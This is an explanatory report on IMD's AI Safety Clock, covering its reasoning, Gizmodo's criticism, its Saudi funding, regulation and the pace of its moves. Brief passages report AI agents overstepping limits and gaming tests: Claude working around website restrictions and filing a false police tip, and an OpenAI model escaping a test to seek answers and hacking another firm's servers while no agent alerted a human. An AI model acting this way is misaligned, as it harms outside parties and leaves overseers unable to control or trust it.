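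Anthropic published a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February, two days before Amodei's public refusal. IMD mistakenly wrote that "shortly afterwards", meaning after the refusal, the company announced that it was replacing the policy with a nonbinding Frontier Safety Roadmap. The roadmap is one part of the new version.

The new version was weaker in an important way, as IMD suggested. It dropped Anthropic's promise to hold back a model that the company could not make safe enough, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused alone, less careful ones would set the pace. It promised instead to publish regular reports on the risks of its models.

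### What would move the clock next?

IMD said in March that the next move would probably depend less on another powerful model than on whether AI crossed certain thresholds. It named several signals to watch but gave no numbers for them, so deciding whether AI has crossed a threshold is a matter of judgement.

One signal was fully autonomous agents that run continuously across organisations with little human oversight. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police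 site about unsolved murders, and Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it, according to Fortune and The Business Times.

A more serious case came from OpenAI. In *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock*, Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, describes how a model escaped from a test to look for the answers and hacked into another AI company's servers (Tang, 2026). Hundreds of agents took part, and none alerted a human. Tang writes that OpenAI's report on the incident disclosed earlier cheating, and that this case came to light only because it harmed an outside company. The agents crossed from one organisation into another without effective oversight, but they were not running continuously, so IMD's first signal has appeared only in part.

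IMD was also watching for long-term strategic planning or coordination between AI systems, and AI systems now clearly coordinate. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, which about 10,000 agents found in 88 hours, according to Live Science. The same month Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of agents wrote in 11 days under one researcher. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in October that AI was starting to work at the frontier of science, "sometimes autonomously" (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 477*).

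These projects also required planning over several days, but people had chosen the goals. The OpenAI test is more troubling in that respect, because the agents coordinated on a break-in that nobody had asked for.

The remaining signal was AI's growing role in military decisions and critical infrastructure. Its military role has grown gradually since March. Trench Art reports that Ukraine extended AI guidance to longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) describes Russia's work towards the same goal. Neither development shows that commanders have handed decisions to AI.

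Infrastructure is harder to judge because IMD's March examples were modest. They included a $1 billion partnership between Nokia and Nvidia to develop mobile networks, and a US plan to draft transport regulations with AI. The OpenAI break-in suggests that IMD may also need to watch for AI that could reach infrastructure by hacking into servers, even if nobody had decided to install it there.

IMD said that where the hand moves next might ultimately depend on whether governance and oversight could mature as fast as the technology. There has been some progress on oversight too. According to Tang, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter in July asking the US government to support international cooperation on the pace at which AI improves itself. In September, amid the alarm that followed the researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, Amodei committed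 to having outside evaluators permanently on site, and Altman soon did the same. Tang argued that such voluntary promises still needed to be backed by international cooperation, which is also Wade's view.

IMD does not appear to have responded publicly to any of these events. The coordination that IMD described in March as a possible threshold had occurred by September, but the clock still showed 18 minutes.

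## How was the clock received, and can its readings be checked?

The clock got most of its press attention, including one scathing article, in its first few months, and large news outlets seem to have ignored its later moves. Outsiders can check the facts IMD gives as its reasons, some of which are wrong, but not the readings themselves, because IMD has not explained how it turns evidence into minutes.

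### Gizmodo's attack

The technology site Gizmodo attacked the clock in October 2024, soon after Wade presented it to readers of TIME. Its article *For the Love of God, Stop Making Inscrutable Doomsday Clocks* called the ticking clock a "once-powerful and now stale metaphor" and complained that IMD had Saudi money but no serious scientific backing. It also argued that fear of a future AI wiping out humanity was just another kind of hype that hid the harm AI was already doing.

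IMD does not seem to have answered Gizmodo directly, but it had already addressed some of these points. It says it copied the Doomsday Clock, a familiar image, because that clock had made people aware of nuclear risks. It also says it wants to raise awareness, not alarm, and does not claim to predict uncontrolled AGI.

Wade's own article in TIME is less modest. He wrote, "This is not alarmism; it's based on hard data," which encourages readers to treat 29 minutes as a measurement. He also wrote that the clock ticks closer to a potential doomsday "every day", although the hand moves only when IMD decides to move it.

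The complaint about the clock's scientific backing is mostly fair. Gizmodo was kinder to the Doomsday Clock because the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists also publishes dozens of detailed articles a year on nuclear weapons and new technologies. One of them, from September 2024, questioned exaggerated claims about AI and biological weapons. IMD is a business school, and the clock's two regular authors specialise in strategy and company performance. IMD says it consults "independent experts" but doesn't name them, and everyone it has quoted to explain the clock's moves works there. It says that "few, if any, true experts exist in the AGI risk space". That is hard to accept, because researchers had been studying the problem for well over a decade.

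Gizmodo's examples of present harm were AI's use of electricity and water, low pay for workers who help train it, and fake nude images. Wade had discussed present harms such as deepfakes and misinformation in TIME. His centre has also published an infographic, "Big AI's Dirty Secret", about the electricity and water that large technology companies use, according to IMD's *Global Center for Digital and AI Transformation*. But the clock has no obvious way to count such harms, because they don't depend on AI escaping control.

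It is less clear that warnings about the future distract people from the present. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this idea in three survey experiments with 10,800 people. Headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more in any case. The experiments measured individuals' worries, so they don't rule out that such warnings distract lawmakers, who have limited time.

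By 2026, OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's servers without anyone asking them to, which weakens Gizmodo's dismissal of AI as "word calculators." But Gizmodo's doubts about the clock do not depend on that dismissal, because the number of minutes could be arbitrary even if the danger is real.

### Does Saudi money still pay for the clock?

TONOMUS gave IMD a grant for a research centre in June 2024, three months before the clock's launch, according to IMD (2024). An advisory board with three representatives each from TONOMUS and IMD oversaw the centre. Wade said the support would let the centre pursue its research "freely and independently". Gizmodo's phrase "Saudi-backed business school" was somewhat loose, since the grant supported only the centre, not the whole school.

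IMD's clock articles from November 2024, December 2024 and September 2025 all end with a note on academic freedom, which says that the views are the authors' own and that TONOMUS does not necessarily share them. The March 2026 article has no such note. IMD offered its "sincere thanks" to TONOMUS on an earlier version of the centre's page, but by 3 December 2026 that page no longer named the company either.

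The sponsorship has therefore probably ended, most likely between September 2025 and March 2026. But IMD does not appear to have announced this, and a sponsor can drop its name from a centre while a grant is still running.

Nothing in the readings suggests that TONOMUS influenced them. TONOMUS sells AI and digital infrastructure, and IMD uses the clock to call for tighter rules on AI, which would be a strange message for such a company to fund. IMD has a more direct interest, because it sells AI courses to executives and advertises them on the clock's page. A clock that keeps AI in the news helps market those courses, regardless of who funds the research.

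### Who noticed the later moves?

Apart from TIME and Gizmodo, the early coverage came mostly from small and specialist publications. The watch magazine Europa Star's playful *Nuclear apocalypse or AI apocalypse?* (2024) asked what would happen if the hands reached midnight and answered, "Nobody knows." It also pointed out that any clock needs a mechanism to regulate how fast its hands move. Improve the News' digest *'AI Safety Clock' Launches* presented one view that the clock is an urgent call for action and another, close to Gizmodo's, that it is "sensationalist AI doomerism".

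Searches for the four later moves found little besides IMD's own articles, and no reports by major newspapers or broadcasters. There is also little sign that academics or governments use the readings. Longterm Wiki, a largely machine-written site about long-term risks, is one of the few reference works to mention the clock. It rates the importance of IMD's September 2025 article at 42 out of 100 and describes it as "a journalistic summary rather than a technical or policy document".

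This matters more for the clock than it would for a research paper, because IMD built it to reach the public and policymakers. In early December 2026, even the home page of Wade's centre did not mention the clock, promoting an index of companies' "AI maturity" instead.

### How the Bulletin sets the Doomsday Clock

The Bulletin's Science and Security Board sets the Doomsday Clock, and the Bulletin publishes the members' names. Each January it announces the time with a long statement of its reasons, even when the hand does not move. In January 2026 the Bulletin moved the hand four seconds closer to midnight, leaving it 85 seconds away. ITWeb reported that the Bulletin's website called this "the closest it has ever been to catastrophe". The reasons included nuclear tensions, climate change, failing international cooperation and the rapid development of AI.

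The Doomsday Clock isn't a scientific instrument either. Martyl Langsdorf, the artist who designed it in 1947, set it at seven minutes to midnight because that looked good to her. *The Doomsday Clock and the Politics of Manufactured Panic* (2026), published by the American conservative site PJ Media, argues that the Bulletin still has no fixed formula and keeps adding threats to its list, which lets political preferences affect the time. The criticism about the formula is correct and applies equally to IMD's clock.

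The Bulletin is easier to hold to account, though, because readers know who made the decision and when to expect the next one. IMD follows no fixed schedule and says it updates the clock "regularly or as developments necessitate". When the clock doesn't change for eight months, outsiders can't tell whether the team reviewed the evidence and found no reason to move it or didn't review the evidence at all.

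The Doomsday Clock has also moved both ways. According to ITWeb, the Bulletin has reset it 27 times, eight of them away from midnight. In 1991, as the Cold War ended and the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty to cut their nuclear arsenals, the Bulletin moved the hand back from 10 to 17 minutes before midnight. It has not moved the hand back since 2010, so an institution that is willing to move its clock back can still go many years without doing so.

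IMD's reading of 18 minutes to midnight and the Doomsday Clock's 85 seconds are not comparable. The Doomsday Clock covers several threats to civilisation, including AI, while IMD's clock covers only AI, and neither organisation has defined how much danger a minute represents. The longer time on IMD's clock therefore does not mean that AI is the lesser worry.

### Is there a formula?

Outsiders cannot check the clock's readings because IMD has not published a score for each of its three dimensions, a way to combine the scores, or a rule for converting the result into minutes. IMD calls quantitative measures "central to the clock's analysis", but the only figures it gives describe how much material it monitors.

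The rule for combining scores could greatly change the reading. Suppose, for illustration, that AI scores 0.8 out of 1 for sophistication, 0.5 for autonomy and 0.3 for execution. The average is 0.53, which would put the hand of a 60-minute dial at 28 minutes to midnight. But IMD's own reasoning about execution is closer to multiplying the scores, which gives 0.12, or 53 minutes to midnight.

IMD describes its 2026 whitepaper, *The AI Shift: Six Months That Redefined How We Live, Work, and Govern*, as an overview of developments from October 2025 to March 2026, covering models, autonomous systems, robots, military uses and regulation. IMD does not mention scores, weights or a formula in that description, though the whitepaper would be a natural place to explain such choices.

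IMD's use of combined expert judgement is just as hard to check, because readers would need to see the individual assessments. Five experts who separately chose times between 17 and 19 minutes would inspire more confidence than five whose answers ranged from 5 to 40, even if both groups averaged 18.

At launch, IMD called the clock a first version and said it expected to update its methods and data regularly. Two years later, its page still gave the same figure of 3,470 news feeds, and the description of the method had not changed since at least May 2025. The team may have improved its work without updating the page, but outsiders cannot tell.

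### Reasons that changed afterwards

Readers can test the clock without a formula by comparing what IMD said about the same move at different times. The first problem appeared within weeks of the launch. In a November 2024 IMD article, Wade said that California's veto and the EU's AI Act had moved the clock, but the article gave the time as 29 minutes, the same as at launch.

The two effects might have cancelled out, or each might have been smaller than a minute. But the AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, before the clock existed, so it could only have affected the starting position. Wade may have meant only that laws and vetoes influence IMD's thinking. In that case, his statement that the clock moves back "each time" governments introduce meaningful guardrails doesn't describe the published readings. IMD listed the veto again among its reasons for the three-minute move in December.

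A second discrepancy concerns that December move. In September 2025 Amit Joshi, a professor of AI, analytics and marketing strategy at IMD, attributed it partly to "the rise of Chinese models". The IMD article from December 2024 mentions no Chinese models, only a Chinese chip from Huawei. DeepSeek released V3, the model that changed many people's view of Chinese AI, eight days after the clock moved.

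Joshi may have been right about what the team had been thinking, since Alibaba and DeepSeek had both released strong models that autumn. But a reader in December could not have known that the team had taken those models into account, and the September article's table of reasons also omits them from the December row.

IMD also counted Trump's revocation of Biden's AI order twice. The revocation could still affect the overall level of risk, but it can't explain a new increase unless its effects have grown, and IMD did not argue that they had.

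### Does regulation move the hand back?

The clock's hand has never moved back, but IMD may still take regulation into account, because a good law might only make a forward move smaller. That would fit Wade's milder claim that rules could "slow down or even reverse" the clock, but not his stronger claim of November 2024. Two laws provide a fair test of the stronger claim.

The first is the part of the EU's AI Act that covers general-purpose models, which began to apply on 2 August 2025. Companies that release such models must now document them and publish a summary of their training data. Those with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The EU's accompanying voluntary code of practice lists loss of control over an AI as one of these risks, which is very close to what the clock is supposed to track.

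Seven weeks later, IMD moved the clock forward four minutes. Its article on the move did not mention these duties and said that governance was "struggling to keep pace". The March 2026 article discussed the AI Act, but only its bans, penalties and military exemption. IMD could reasonably have given the new duties little weight, since the European Commission could not fine model developers for breaking them until August 2026, but it did not make that argument.

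The second law is California's SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, ten days after the clock's biggest move. It took effect on 1 January 2026, in the middle of the period that IMD's next update covered. Large developers of advanced models must publish how they deal with catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades its developer's control. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, and the law protects employees who report safety concerns.

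SB 53 is weaker than the bill Newsom vetoed; it has no kill-switch requirement, for example. Still, IMD had treated the veto as a reason to move the hand forward, and it said nothing when Newsom signed the replacement. In its March 2026 article, IMD described US policy as moving in the opposite direction from Europe's and cited Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws, but did not mention SB 53, the most relevant state law then in force.

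IMD did include some good news. In March it listed new safety research, an American effort to set standards for AI agents, and Finland's new enforcement powers, but it didn't say whether the clock would have moved forward by more than two minutes without them.

The clock's structure may be part of the problem. IMD calls regulation "central" to its assessment, but the table in its September 2025 article has columns only for sophistication, autonomy and execution. IMD put deregulation under execution, although repealing a rule does not make an AI better at acting on the physical world. A separate column for safeguards would at least show when IMD thought they had improved.

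### Is the hand speeding up?

In September 2025 IMD wrote that the clock's nine-minute advance over its first year highlighted "the accelerating pace of risk escalation". The hand had in fact slowed. It moved five minutes in the first five months of that year and four in the next seven, and then slowed further:

| Period | Minutes moved | Length in months | Minutes per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| September to December 2024 | 3 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
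| December 2024 to February 2025 | 2 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| February to September 2025 | 4 | 6.8 | 0.6 |
| September 2025 to March 2026 | 2 | 5.8 | 0.3 |

The first figure assumes that the clock launched on 26 September 2024, the date in the file name of the picture with IMD's announcement. An earlier launch that month would lower the figure to as little as 0.8, but the later slowdown would remain. If IMD has not moved the hand since March 2026, the current rate is zero.

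IMD could still be right that risk was accelerating, because a minute near midnight might represent a larger increase in danger than a minute earlier on the dial. If danger doubled with every four minutes the hand moved, starting from 1 at launch, it would have reached 1.7 in December 2024, 4.8 in September 2025 and 6.7 in March 2026. It would have risen by about 0.25 a month between launch and December 2024 and by 0.34 a month between September 2025 and March 2026, even though the hand moved more slowly in the later period.

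A change in the clock's rate may also have more mundane explanations. IMD publishes readings in whole minutes on dates it chooses, so the change may only reflect the timing of its updates. A cautious team may also take smaller steps as the clock nears midnight because fewer minutes remain.

But IMD says the clock is a signal of trends, so the mismatch is awkward. A reader would conclude from the articles alone that the danger was growing faster and faster, but from a plot of the readings that its growth was slowing. Without a definition of a minute, readers can't tell which conclusion is right.

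The same gap makes it pointless to work out when the clock will reach midnight. At its average speed from launch to March 2026, the hand would get there around August 2028. At the speed of the first three months it would arrive in July 2027, and at the speed of the last update, in August 2030. The hand has not moved since that update, and would never reach midnight if it stayed still.
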